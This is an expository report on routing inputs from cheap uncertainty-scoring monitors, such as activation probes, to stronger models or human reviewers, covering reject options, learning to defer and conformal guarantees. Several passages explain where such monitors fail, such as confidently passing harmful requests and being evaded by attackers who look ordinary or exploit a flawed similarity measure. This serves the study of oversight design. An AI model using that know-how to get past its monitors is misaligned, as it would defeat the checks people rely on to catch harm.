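# Using a Model's Own Uncertainty to Trigger Extra Oversight

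## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

Uncertainty-triggered oversight is a way of deciding which inputs to an AI system get a more thorough check. A smaller, faster model scores every input. When a score passes a threshold, the system sends that input to a slower but better reviewer, either a larger model or a person. The smaller model handles the rest alone. Researchers have proposed or built versions of this for diagnosing patients, catching misuse of chatbots and supervising software agents.

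The proposal aims to limit the cost of oversight. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a paper on guarding Google's Gemini language models, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out that running a second, comparably capable model over every exchange could double the bill. Human readers would cost far more. The expensive check therefore has to be rationed, and it is an open question whether the cheap model's own uncertainty is a good way to decide when to use it.

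*Escalation* means sending an input to a stronger or more expensive check instead of accepting the first model's decision. The *expert* is the human or machine that receives the escalated inputs. *Abstention* is declining to decide, with or without handing the case to someone else. A *cascade* is a sequence of checkers, cheapest first, in which only some inputs reach the later ones. In systems that monitor language models, the first checker is often an *activation probe*, a small classifier that takes as input the numbers a language model computes internally while producing its answer. The language model computes these numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation.

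Designers often choose the threshold to fit a budget for oversight. *LEASH* (2026), for example, concerns agents that operate a computer on a user's behalf, with a weak agent that can hand a task over to a strong one. One gate can trigger the handover before the task begins, and a second can trigger it while the task runs. Suppose the designers want to hand over 20% of tasks in all, and the first gate takes 10%. The second gate must then take (0.20 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10), or about 11%, of the remaining tasks. The designers set both thresholds from the scores of a reference set of tasks, using only the ranking of those scores. This controls how much work the strong agent gets, but it doesn't guarantee any limit on how many failures stay below the threshold.

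### Where the idea came from

The idea is much older than language models. In pattern recognition it is called the *reject option*, which lets a classifier output "no decision" instead of one of its ordinary labels. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces it to work by C. K. Chow in 1957. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow derived a general relation between how often a system rejects and how often it errs. Chow's rule is to reject whenever the probability of the most likely label falls below a cutoff, which depends on how bad errors and rejections are.

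Later work divided the system into a predictor, which makes the decision, and a rejector, which judges whether to accept it. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, describes this division and gives two reasons for rejecting. In *ambiguity rejection*, the input falls in a region where the predictor has not captured the link between inputs and labels, perhaps because the two classes overlap there. In *novelty rejection*, the input is too unlike anything in the training data. A rejector placed before the predictor and limited to comparing inputs with the training data can typically do only novelty rejection, since it has no access to the predictor's output. A rejector that uses the predictor's output can also catch ambiguous cases, but it is only as good as the *confidence score* it relies on, the number meant to show how likely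 the predictor's decision is to be right.

AI safety researchers took up the idea out of a different concern, that a model would face conditions unlike those it was trained in. Amodei and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, imagined a cleaning robot that learned its job on factory floors and then moved to an office, where it might use harsh chemicals on the furniture or try to wash a pet. They wanted such a model to still perform well much of the time, and to recognise when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or ask a person. They also noted that a diagnostic classifier can be wrong with such high confidence that it never flags the case for a person to check. Even when a system does ask for help, it may be unclear what to ask, and in an emergency there may be no time to wait for an answer.

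In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) compared the oversight of machine-learning systems with that of nuclear power plants and air traffic control. They wanted detectors for *out-of-distribution* (OOD) inputs, which are drawn from a different source or population than the training data. On noticing such an input, a detector would trigger a fail-safe and flag the case for a human. False alarms had to be rare, because operators who hear too many stop responding. They also asked for *calibration*, which means that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right at that confidence. If a calibrated model gives a 70% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, it rains on about seventy of them.

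In the same agenda, Hendrycks and colleagues extended anomaly detection from accidents to misuse. They argued that malicious users have a reason to try new tactics, since familiar ones are easier to block. This is plausible for attackers who face only a filter for known tactics, but much less so for attackers who suspect that an anomaly detector is running, because their best move is then to look ordinary. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, warning that detection could become especially hard once malicious users have machine learning tools to help them evade it.

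### Suspicion, uncertainty and unfamiliarity

"Escalate the doubtful cases" can describe three quite different rules, and discussions of the subject slide between them.

The first checker may escalate an input because it looks harmful, a signal which this report calls *suspicion*. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a system for the company's Claude models in which a probe screens all traffic and any exchange it marks as suspicious goes to a more powerful classifier. Because a flagged exchange gets a second check instead of a refusal, Anthropic can tolerate more false alarms at the first stage than it could if every alarm blocked a user. The probe does not have to be uncertain about an exchange to flag it.

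*Uncertainty* here means that the first model's score does not clearly classify an input. Kramár and colleagues built a cascade that uses this signal. Its first model is a probe, and its score has two thresholds. Inputs that score below the lower threshold pass, those above the upper one count as harmful, and only those in between go to a language model. In one configuration, about 8% of cases fell in between.

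Suppose a probe scores three messages for harmfulness at 0.03, 0.50 and 0.97 (invented numbers). A suspicion rule with a threshold of 0.40 escalates the second and third to the expert. A middle-band rule running from 0.20 to 0.80 escalates only the second, and treats the third as harmful with no further check.

The term "uncertain" also needs a definition. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used a probe to look for conversations whose text suggests that serious harm could follow. They escalated the cases whose scores ranked closest to the median, so a 10% budget covers the 45th to the 55th percentile. They preferred the median to a score of 0.5 because their probe was imperfectly calibrated. Half the conversations in their test sets were high-stakes, so the median fell roughly at the boundary between high-stakes conversations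 and the rest. Live traffic is rarely so balanced. If one message in a thousand is harmful, the median message is ordinary, and applying the same rule would use the whole budget on ordinary messages.

The third signal is *unfamiliarity*. An *anomaly score* measures how far an input, or the model's internal response to it, lies from a reference set of normal cases. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of research on the inner workings of neural networks, describes a version that uses only the model's internal activity. It would flag an action that the model takes for abnormal reasons, even if nobody can yet identify those reasons.

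*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model's uncertainty should not be used as a stand-in for unfamiliarity, because a model can be confident about unfamiliar inputs and uncertain about familiar ones. A classifier trained on cats and dogs may label an airplane with great confidence if the airplane shares the features that separate cats from dogs. A classifier can also be uncertain which label to choose for a photograph that shows several objects, even when the photograph comes from the collection it was trained on. In both cases, the classifier's uncertainty is about which of its known labels fits best, not whether the input belongs with the training data.

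### Missing knowledge and ambiguous cases

Textbooks distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from something the model has not learned, while *aleatoric* uncertainty comes from the case itself. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrates the first with a classifier trained on a hundred dogs and a single cat. It does badly on cats, and more pictures of cats would fix this. He illustrates the second by measuring a table with a ruler. The readings vary slightly, and repeating the measurement does not make each new reading less noisy. Disagreement among the people who label training data is also aleatoric.

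This distinction affects the *value of escalation*, which is how much more likely the expert is than the first model to decide a given input correctly. Escalation helps if the first model lacks knowledge that the expert has. If the case is ambiguous, the expert may do no better. For example, when someone asks a chatbot how to open a front door without the key, the message does not show whether the writer is a locked-out tenant or a burglar. A larger model given the same message would lack that information too.

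But whether uncertainty counts as irreducible, as part of "the case itself", depends on what the analysis allows one to find out. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) notes that someone who knew a coin's full physical state could predict a toss better than chance, even though the coin toss is the standard example of pure chance. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, make the same point about conversation, where a follow-up question can clear up an ambiguous request. A human reviewer who can ask the tenant a question, or look at the account's history, is therefore more useful than one who sees only the message.

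Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, disputes the other half of the textbook account, that more data removes epistemic uncertainty. Suppose every training example comes from place A, where the labels are fair coin flips, while at place B every label equals one hidden bit. One example from B would reveal the bit, but a million more from A would leave the learner as uncertain about B as before. Similarly, a monitor trained on ordinary traffic probably won't learn about an attack that never appears there from another month of the same traffic. An expert who knows of the attack from elsewhere could supply the missing example, but only if the input reaches the expert.

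In principle, a system should escalate the cases where the expert knows more than the model, but not those the expert couldn't resolve either. Current uncertainty estimates don't separate these cases well. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments in which standard estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so both estimates put the inputs in much the same order.

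### Harmful requests need not be confusing

Neither kind of uncertainty is a measure of harm. The table crosses the two properties, using invented requests to a chatbot.

| | Clear | Confusing |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | A recipe for lentil soup | An administrator pastes in attack code and asks which of the company's own servers it would affect |
| Harmful | A plainly worded order for ransomware to lock a hospital's files | An intruder asks for help probing a firm's network and falsely claims to have its permission |

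Routing uncertain cases to an expert sends the expert requests from both system administrators and intruders. These requests are hard to tell apart, and both warrant review. Kramár and colleagues chose cyber misuse as their test domain partly because harmful prompts closely resemble common and valuable requests from people defending their systems.

The ransomware order may not produce any uncertainty. If the small model is a good harm classifier, it scores the message near 1 and the system blocks it without using the expert's time. But a harm classifier with a blind spot can confidently score the order near 0, and a rule that escalates only uncertain scores will let it through. The confidence score may also measure something other than harm. If it measures how sure the chatbot is of its answer, the ransomware order can score as high as the soup request, because whether a model can write a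 program is a separate question from whether it should.

### What a two per cent budget buys

All of this is harder when harmful messages are rare. For example, a hypothetical service handles 1,000,000 messages a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. It escalates 2% of all messages to human reviewers, including 60% of the harmful ones.

The reviewers then receive 20,000 messages a day. If they recognise every harmful message they see, they find 600, or 3% of what they read, and the other 400 harmful messages go through. At one minute per message, the reading takes about 333 hours a day, which requires about 42 people working eight-hour shifts without a break.

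The score helps reviewers find thirty times as many harmful messages as they would by reading 20,000 messages picked at random, which would include about 20 harmful ones. Still, 97 of every 100 messages they read are harmless. The service also misses two in every five harmful messages, yet it could truthfully say that 99.96% of the messages it let through unreviewed were harmless. If only 100 messages a day were harmful and the same share of them were escalated, reviewers would find 60 in the same 333 hours of reading.

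Raising the escalation rate to 5% would give reviewers 50,000 messages and about 833 hours of reading a day. This would help only if the missed messages score just below the old threshold, and a harmful message that the cheap model confidently passes may score far below it. The extra load costs money and, if the expert is a person, also takes up their attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models human approval of coding agents' actions, with reviewers who tire as requests pile up, and finds that safety peaks at an escalation rate below 100%. Past that point, each additional request makes the reviewer more likely to approve without reading. The result comes from applying a model of fatigue to real scored data, not from observing reviewers, so it is better evidence that such a peak can exist than of where it lies.

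## When deferring on low confidence is the right rule

Chow's rule escalates an input when doing so has a lower expected loss than accepting the model's label. Let a wrong decision have a loss of 1 and escalation a loss of c, and assume for now that the expert is never wrong. If the first model's preferred label is right with probability p, accepting it has an expected loss of 1 − p, while escalating has a loss of c on every input. Escalating is therefore better when 1 − p > c, or equivalently p < 1 − c. At c = 0.05, the system should accept the model's label whenever it is at least 95% likely to be right and escalate all other inputs.

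With only two labels, the more likely one always has a probability of at least one half. If an error carries a penalty of 1 and an escalation carries a penalty of c, a system should therefore never escalate when c is 0.5 or more. Work on the two-label problem takes c to be between 0 and 0.5 for this reason, as *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) describes.

Some errors are worse than others. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives a general rule that accounts for this, which is to escalate when the expected loss of the best available decision exceeds c, the loss from a review. Suppose that passing a harmful message has a loss of 100, blocking a harmless one has a loss of 1, and a review has a loss of 0.5 (invented numbers). If a message is harmful with probability q, the expected loss is 100q for passing it and 1 −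 q for blocking it. Passing is better than review only when q is below 0.005, and blocking is better only when q is above 0.5. The reviewer should get everything in between, including a message that is 98% likely to be harmless, which a 95% confidence cutoff on the top label would let through.

### The trade-off between coverage and risk

*Coverage* is the share of inputs that the first model decides itself. *Selective risk* is its average loss on those inputs, which equals its error rate if every error costs 1. Suppose a model gives its top label a probability of 99% on 60 inputs, 90% on 30 and 60% on 10, and that these probabilities are correct. If the model decides all 100 inputs, it makes 7.6 errors on average. If the system escalates the ten least certain inputs, coverage falls to 90% and the error rate on the rest falls to 4%. Escalating the next thirty as well leaves 60% coverage and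 a 1% error rate. Plotting selective risk against coverage for every threshold gives the *risk-coverage curve*.

That calculation needed no labelled test cases, because the relation in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* gives the error rate from how often the rule rejects at each threshold. This works only if the probabilities are right.

A designer may not know how much worse an error is than a review. Franc and colleagues therefore compare Chow's problem with two that don't require this knowledge. One is to maximise coverage while keeping selective risk below a set limit, and the other is to minimise selective risk while keeping coverage above a set minimum. They prove that all three have the same kind of solution, which is to escalate inputs whose expected loss is above a threshold and, if necessary, choose at random among those exactly on it. A designer can therefore limit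 the share of inputs sent for review instead of specifying c. Setting the threshold from a limited sample adds further error, which conformal methods are designed to control.

When a budget sets the threshold, only the order of the scores matters. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, measures how far a model's curve falls short of an ideal one in which all its wrong answers rank last. With that ideal ranking, the model in the example above would make no errors until coverage passed about 92%. Rabanser divides the shortfall into five sources of error and concludes that calibration alone cannot repair a bad ranking. If a correction turns every 0.99 into 0.90 and every 0.90 into 0.75, the reported confidence may become more accurate, but the same inputs still rank last.

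Calibration does matter when the threshold is calculated from c, because the rule then treats the score as a probability. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. For example, a classifier that is overconfident about one label needs a stricter cutoff for that label than for the others.

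### When the expert can be wrong

Real experts make mistakes, and they make more on some inputs than on others. Let p₁ be the chance that the first model is right about an input, p₂ the chance that the expert is right, and c the cost of consulting the expert. If the first model handles the input, the expected loss is 1 − p₁. If the system escalates it, the expected loss is 1 − p₂ + c. Escalating has the lower expected loss when p₂ − p₁ > c.

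Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues prove in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) that this is the best possible rule for a two-model cascade. The difference p₂ − p₁ is the value of escalation. If the expert is perfect, p₂ = 1 and the rule reduces to Chow's. A confidence threshold uses p₁ but ignores p₂.

Here are four invented inputs with c = 0.05.

| First model right | Expert right | Value of escalation | Cost if kept | Cost if escalated |
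|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 60% | −0.10 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 0.099 | 0.10 | 0.051 |
| 97% | 99.9% | 0.029 | 0.03 | 0.051 |

Only the third input is worth escalating. Escalating it alone gives a total expected loss of 0.831, compared with 0.88 if the model keeps all four. If only one input can be escalated, a confidence rule picks the first, where the expert can't help. Chow's cutoff of 95% would escalate the first three, for a total expected loss of 1.031, which is worse than having no expert.

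Jitkrittum and colleagues also calculate the loss from a wrong routing decision, which is the distance between the value of escalation and c. Sending the first input to the expert loses 0.05, and failing to send the third loses 0.049. The loss is almost zero for inputs near the threshold, so a rough estimate of the difference can be good enough.

### Where confidence suffices and where it fails

Confidence thresholding is optimal when sorting inputs by p₁ gives the same order as sorting them by p₁ − p₂. The simplest case is an expert, perfect or not, with the same error rate on every input. Thresholding can also be optimal when the expert's error rate varies. Suppose the first model is 60%, 80% and 95% likely to be right on three inputs, and the expert is 85%, 93% and 97% likely to be right. The expert finds the same inputs hard, but deferring raises the chance of a correct answer by 25,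 13 and 2 percentage points, so the input the first model is least confident about is still the best one to send.

This may explain why such a simple rule has performed so well. Jitkrittum and colleagues note that earlier studies often found it as good as more complicated methods. They identify three settings where it fails and run an image-classification experiment on each.

In the first case, the first model was a small network trained on all the categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The second was a specialist, a larger network trained on every dog picture but only a fraction of the others. When it was trained on all of the others, knowing its confidence added little. When it was trained on just 4% or 2% of them, the rule that used only the first model's confidence kept sending pictures without dogs to the dog specialist, and a rule that compared the two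 models' confidence was clearly more accurate for the same number of escalations.

That comparison requires running the second model on every input, which a cascade is meant to avoid. Jitkrittum and colleagues therefore trained a very small network to predict the value of escalation from the first model's output probabilities alone. The network recovered part of the gain, especially when the system escalated few inputs. Monitors of language model traffic can use the same kind of trained predictor.

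In the second setting, some of the labels are unreliable. The experimenters gave random labels to the training images from 10 or 25 of the 100 categories in another collection, CIFAR-100. Both models did badly on those categories. The confidence rule still used its deferrals on them, while the trained predictors learned to leave them with the first model. These are the ambiguous cases from the previous section, where the expert does no better than the model.

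The third setting is a change in the data between training and use. Some categories had 500 training images each and others only 50, but the test set contained all categories equally. The larger model did better on the rare categories, and one of the trained predictors learned to escalate them. That predictor's advantage grew with the imbalance. This is a mild shift, in which familiar categories appear in new proportions. Jitkrittum and colleagues leave inputs from outside the training distribution to future work.

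Predictors trained to anticipate the second model's errors can also fail. When the second model's training included 8% of the non-dog images, its errors became harder to predict, and one predictor fitted its training data closely but failed on new images. If nothing in the first model's output indicates where the second model will err, the best available prediction is the same for every input, and the system is back to deferring whenever the first model's confidence falls below a threshold.

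The experimenters built each setting to produce the failure, so the results don't show how common these failures are. They do suggest that confidence is a sensible default signal for when a weaker general-purpose model should defer to a stronger one. Human reviewers seem more like specialists, since an account's history may help them judge an ambiguous request but not an unfamiliar piece of attack code.

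### Training the router on the expert's record

If the expert is better on some cases than others, the system can learn which from past decisions. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, named this approach *learning to defer*. Training minimises the sum of the model's loss on the examples the system keeps and the expert's actual loss on the examples it hands over. Madras and colleagues prove that if the expert's loss is the same on every example, this is equivalent to the older method of adding a fixed penalty each time the model declines to predict.

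Their example is a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, but does poorly on the type without pigment. An ordinary reject option would send those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising that type, the patient is better off with the uncertain model. Conversely, a doctor may know some illness so well that the model should hand over even cases it is fairly sure about.

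*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) shows how to train an ordinary neural network to either predict a label or defer to an expert. Each training example consists of an input, the correct label and the expert's label. The network has one output for each label and an extra output for "defer". Training pushes up the correct label's output on every example, and also pushes up the "defer" output on examples the expert labeled correctly.

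Let e be the chance that the expert is right about an input. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the output for each label approaches that label's probability divided by 1 + e, and the "defer" output approaches e / (1 + e). The denominators are equal, so choosing the largest output compares the probability of the model's best label with the chance that the expert is right. If the best label has a probability of 0.6 and the expert is right 80% of the time, the outputs are 0.33 and 0.44, and the system defers. This is the optimal rule with c = 0, and Mozannar and Sontag note that a penalty for using the expert is easy to add.

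Mozannar and Sontag argue for training the classifier and the deferral rule together, so that the classifier can concentrate on the inputs the expert won't handle. The alternative is to train a classifier and a separate predictor of the expert's accuracy, then compare the two. They argue that a classifier trained alone uses some of its limited capacity on inputs the expert would have handled anyway. In one test on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, they simulated an expert who was perfect on five categories and guessed on the others. With only 2,000 training images, the classifier and expert combined reached 70.1% accuracy under joint training, against 62.3% under separate training.

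Joint training's advantage is less clear when the expert's time is expensive. In another test, the simulated expert imitated human annotators who were right about 95% of the time. Joint training gave a combined accuracy of 96.3%, against 95.1% for separate training, but it escalated 48% of the images instead of 21%. If a review costs more than about 4% of what an error costs, the separately trained system is cheaper. The comparison is a little unfair to joint training, because its objective didn't penalize escalation, but it shows why accuracy figures for such systems mean little without the escalation rate.

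Combining two decision-makers can also do more harm than either does alone. In a set of tweets labelled for hate speech and offensive language, Mozannar and Sontag compared how often tweets in African-American English and other tweets were wrongly flagged. The gap in these rates was 0.226 for the classifier and 0.03 for a simulated expert with equal accuracy on both groups. When the separately trained method combined them, the gap rose to 0.449.

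All these experts were simulated, so the experimenters could get a decision from them on every training example. A deployed system that records reviewers' decisions only on escalated inputs has no data on how they would have handled the others. Useful data is even scarcer when harms are rare. In the earlier example, where one message in a thousand is harmful, a reviewer who labelled 10,000 random messages would see about ten harmful ones, too few to learn reliably which harmful messages the reviewer recognises.

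The expert's performance also depends on what information the system passes along. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, extend the method to a router that chooses both an expert and the extra information that expert receives, with a penalty for each. They show that combining separate training objectives for the two choices can lead to the wrong policy even with unlimited data, because the value of information such as an account history depends on who reads it.

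### Learning when to ask

An agent that learns on the job starts without reliable estimates of p₁ or p₂, and its decisions already count while it learns. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) sets a strict standard for such a learner, called KWIK after the title. In each round the learner receives an input, possibly the hardest one for it. It must either give an accurate answer or reply "I don't know", after which it observes the outcome. A single inaccurate answer fails the run, and the chance of a failed run must stay below a chosen limit. The number of "I don't know" replies must also stay under a fixed bound, however long the run lasts.

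The simplest method keeps a list of every hypothesis that fits the observations so far. If all of them give the same answer for the new input, the learner gives that answer. If they disagree, the learner asks, and the reply eliminates at least one. In the paper's example, a bar owner wants to predict fights. One patron starts a fight whenever they are there, unless a certain other patron is also there to keep the peace. With ten patrons there are 1,024 possible groups, but only 90 ways to assign the two roles, so the owner needs to ask at most 89 times.

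A KWIK learner asks only when it lacks knowledge, so it can stop asking even when its top label has a low probability. Suppose it must estimate how often a coin lands heads, to within 0.1 and with 95% reliability. By a standard bound, 185 observed tosses are enough. After that the learner never asks again, even if the coin is fair and every toss remains unpredictable. A confidence threshold applied to the individual tosses would escalate them forever.

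Forbidding mistakes can force a learner to ask many more questions. For rules of the form "true if all of these conditions hold", with n candidate conditions, a learner that is allowed to guess makes at most n + 1 mistakes, while a KWIK learner may need a number of questions that grows like 2^(n/2). The accuracy guarantee also assumes that the true rule is among those the learner considers, an assumption that *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (2011) relaxes.

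### Avoiding catastrophe by asking for help

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that can make irreparable mistakes. At each step it either acts or asks a mentor, who demonstrates what to do. The agent's score is its chance of avoiding catastrophe on every step, which is the product of its chances at each step. Small risks accumulate quickly, so an agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through a thousand steps safely. Plaut and colleagues want the agent to become nearly as safe as the mentor over the whole run, while the share of steps on which it asks for help shrinks towards zero.

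The central assumption is that knowledge transfers between similar situations. If a mentor showed that an action was right in one situation, repeating it in another increases the danger by at most a constant times the distance between the two situations.

Even so, their first theorem shows that, in the worst case, any agent that asks the mentor for help on a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides situations into many small sections, each with its own safe action, so that knowing the safe action in one section reveals nothing about the next. There are more sections than questions, so the agent must guess in most of them. Each wrong guess is only slightly dangerous, but there are far more steps than sections, so the danger adds up. For example, with a million steps, 10,000 sections, 1,000 questions and a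 transfer constant of 1, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is well below one in ten thousand.

The positive theorem also assumes that the mentor's behaviour belongs to a known class of policies simple enough to learn in an ordinary setting without catastrophes. The agent keeps a weighted set of candidate policies, which it updates by asking occasional random questions. It uses one of these policies to choose a possible action, then looks for a similar past situation in which the mentor took that action. If it finds none, it asks the mentor. Learning the policies limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and checking for a similar situation limits how dangerous each mistake can be. The total extra risk and the share of steps with a question both go to zero as the run gets longer.

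So the trigger is unfamiliarity, and a candidate policy with almost all the weight behind it still has to pass the check.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result to agents whose actions affect which situations they meet later and that must achieve something besides staying safe. They acknowledge that the algorithm is not ready for use. The share of steps on which the agent asks a question falls, but very slowly when situations have many features. Ignoring constants, their bound for ten features allows about 530,000 questions in the first million steps.

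The method also needs an exact measure of similarity, which the paper compares to having a perfect detector of out-of-distribution inputs. In its example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry similar risks, but if the danger jumps at 3 mm, a measure based on size alone would wrongly treat them as alike. Anyone trying to get a harmful request past a monitor would look for such a flaw. The theorems still hold when an adversary chooses the inputs, as long as the measured distances are accurate.

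Finally, the mentor replaces Chow's perfect expert. The theorems allow the mentor to make mistakes, but they guarantee only that the agent will do about as well as the mentor, so the guarantee is useless if the mentor is unsafe. They also assume that the mentor follows a fixed policy and answers every question, which a tired reviewer with a long queue may not do. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better not to build an application if no mentor for it is almost always safe.

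## Guarantees from conformal methods

Chow's rule needs accurate probabilities, and the algorithms for asking a mentor need an exact measure of similarity. *Conformal prediction*, which needs neither, uses a sample of labelled examples to set a threshold that keeps the error rate below a chosen limit. This holds even if the model's scores are poor, although poor scores make the system escalate more often. The guarantee can fail if later inputs differ from the sample.

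### From calibration scores to a threshold

The designer first sets aside *calibration examples* not used in training. Each one gets a *nonconformity score*, which measures how badly its correct label fits the model's output. A common choice is one minus the probability the model assigns to that label. The designer sorts the n scores from smallest to largest and, for an error level α, takes the score at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. With 999 examples and an error level of 5%, that is the 950th smallest score.

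The system scores every possible label for a new input in the same way and keeps those that score at or below the threshold. These labels form the *prediction set*. The *inclusion rate* is the share of prediction sets that contain the correct label, and here it is at least 95%. In papers on conformal prediction, the term for this rate is "coverage", which had a different meaning in the previous section.

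The proof needs only *exchangeability*, the assumption that the new input and the calibration examples could be shuffled without changing their joint distribution. The score of the new input's correct label is then equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000 scores. It has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 950, in which case the prediction set contains the correct label. The argument works for any model, however inaccurate.

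Suppose the 950th score is 0.80. The system then keeps every label with a probability of at least 0.20. If a message has a 97% probability of being harmful, its set contains one label, so the system can decide alone. If the probability is 60%, the set contains both labels, and the system escalates. But the 5% limit on errors applies to all messages, including those the system escalates. A set with both labels always includes the correct one, so if 80% of messages get both, all the errors fall on the other 20%, and up to a quarter of the system's own decisions could be wrong.

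For anomaly detection, the calibration examples are all normal inputs, and the score measures how unusual an input looks. The *p-value* of a new input is (k + 1)/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration examples and k is how many of them look at least as unusual as the new input. If 30 of 999 calibration examples do, the p-value is 31/1,000, or 0.031. A detector that flags every p-value of 0.05 or less raises a false alarm on at most 5% of normal inputs.

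This limits false alarms on normal inputs, but not how many dangerous inputs the detector misses. A detector that scores inputs at random satisfies the guarantee and misses 95% of dangerous inputs. A 5% false alarm rate may also be too high for the reviewers. In the earlier example of a service with 999,000 harmless messages a day, it means up to 49,950 false alarms, but the reviewers can read only 20,000 messages. A much lower rate needs more calibration data, because with n calibration examples a p-value can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1).

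### Certifying an error rate

Designers often want to limit a quantity such as the share of accepted decisions that are wrong. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) defines *risk* as the average loss on new inputs, where the designer chooses the loss. *Learn then Test* (2021) gives a way to limit this risk. For each candidate threshold, the designer tests the hypothesis that the risk exceeds the limit, and uses the threshold only if the calibration data reject that hypothesis.

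Suppose the designer wants 90% confidence that fewer than 1% of accepted cases are wrong. If the true error rate were 1%, the probability of seeing no errors in n accepted cases would be 0.99ⁿ. This first falls below 10% at n = 230, so the designer needs 230 accepted cases without an error. If the sample contains one error, the number rises to 388. The 90% refers to the draw of calibration examples, so for up to one draw in ten, the designer could accept a threshold that is too loose.

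Trying many thresholds makes it more likely that a bad one passes by luck. The simplest correction divides the allowed 10% chance of failure equally among the candidates. With 100 candidates, each must pass at 99.9% confidence, which takes 688 cases without an error. Alternatively, each test can use the full 10% if the designer fixes the order of the tests in advance, from the strictest threshold to the loosest, and stops at the first failure.

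When harm is rare, a low error rate among accepted cases shows very little about how well a monitor works. If one message in a thousand is harmful, a random sample of 230 messages will contain no harmful ones 79% of the time, so a monitor that accepts everything would usually get the certificate.

To limit misses instead, the designer must calibrate on harmful messages. Certifying that fewer than 1% of them get through requires the monitor to catch all of 230 harmful examples. Finding that many in random traffic means reading about 230,000 messages. Researchers can write harmful examples themselves, but these may not be exchangeable with what real attackers send.

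### Conformal abstention for language models

*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) introduced the use of conformal methods to decide when a language model should decline to answer. The system takes an answer from Google's Gemini Pro, samples ten more answers to the same question and asks the model how many match the first. It abstains if too few do, so it can't catch a wrong answer that the model gives every time.

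The threshold comes from *conformal risk control*, which keeps the average risk below a limit. This average also covers the other calibration samples the designer might have drawn. One experiment set a 10% limit and used questions about when a person could have been at a given place. With 3,200 calibration questions, the matching method abstained on 11.7% of test questions and answered 8.2% wrongly. With a score based on the model's probability for its own answer, the error rate was similar, but the system abstained on 21.9%. With only 15 calibration questions, the matching method abstained on about half.

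This guarantee limits the share of all questions that the system answers wrongly, with abstentions counted as harmless. A system that answers only 20% of questions and gets half of those wrong still meets a 10% limit. People who rely on the answers care more about the error rate among those answers.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, Dong and Shinnou (2026) limit that rate directly, using the exact binomial calculation that gave the figure of 230. They tested seven small open models. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, a 5% limit made Llama-3.1-8B abstain on 28% of questions and Qwen2.5-7B on 61%. For Vicuna-7B, the method found no acceptable threshold in 99 of 100 random splits of the data. At a 10% limit, Llama abstained on only 6% of questions.

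Some of this abstention is unavoidable. If a model is wrong on a share μ of questions, it must abstain on at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of all questions to keep the error rate among its answers at or below α. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) attributes this limit to Kotte. Only a perfect score, which rejects only wrong answers, could reach it. Llama was wrong on 11.5% of the TriviaQA questions, so the minimum for a 5% error limit was about 7%. The rest of its 28% abstention rate came from imperfect scores and the safety margin for a limited sample.

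Dong and Shinnou's theorem also corrects for trying many thresholds, but their experiments do not. They omit the correction on the grounds that the tests have a fixed order, yet the published algorithm continues past failed thresholds and keeps the last one that passes. Average error rates still stayed below the limits in nearly all settings. The exceptions were settings where few splits produced any threshold. On a set of commonsense questions, Vicuna-13B passed the 5% test in 14 of 100 splits, and its error rate in those averaged 5.5%, as one would expect if some thresholds passed by luck.

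Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, let the designer choose the abstention rate and then calculate a lower limit on accuracy among the questions answered. The limit is roughly the model's overall accuracy times the share of correct answers that the abstention threshold keeps, divided by the share of questions answered. For example, if a model is right on 60% of questions and the threshold keeps half of its answers, including 75% of the correct ones, the model is right on 90% of the questions it answers.

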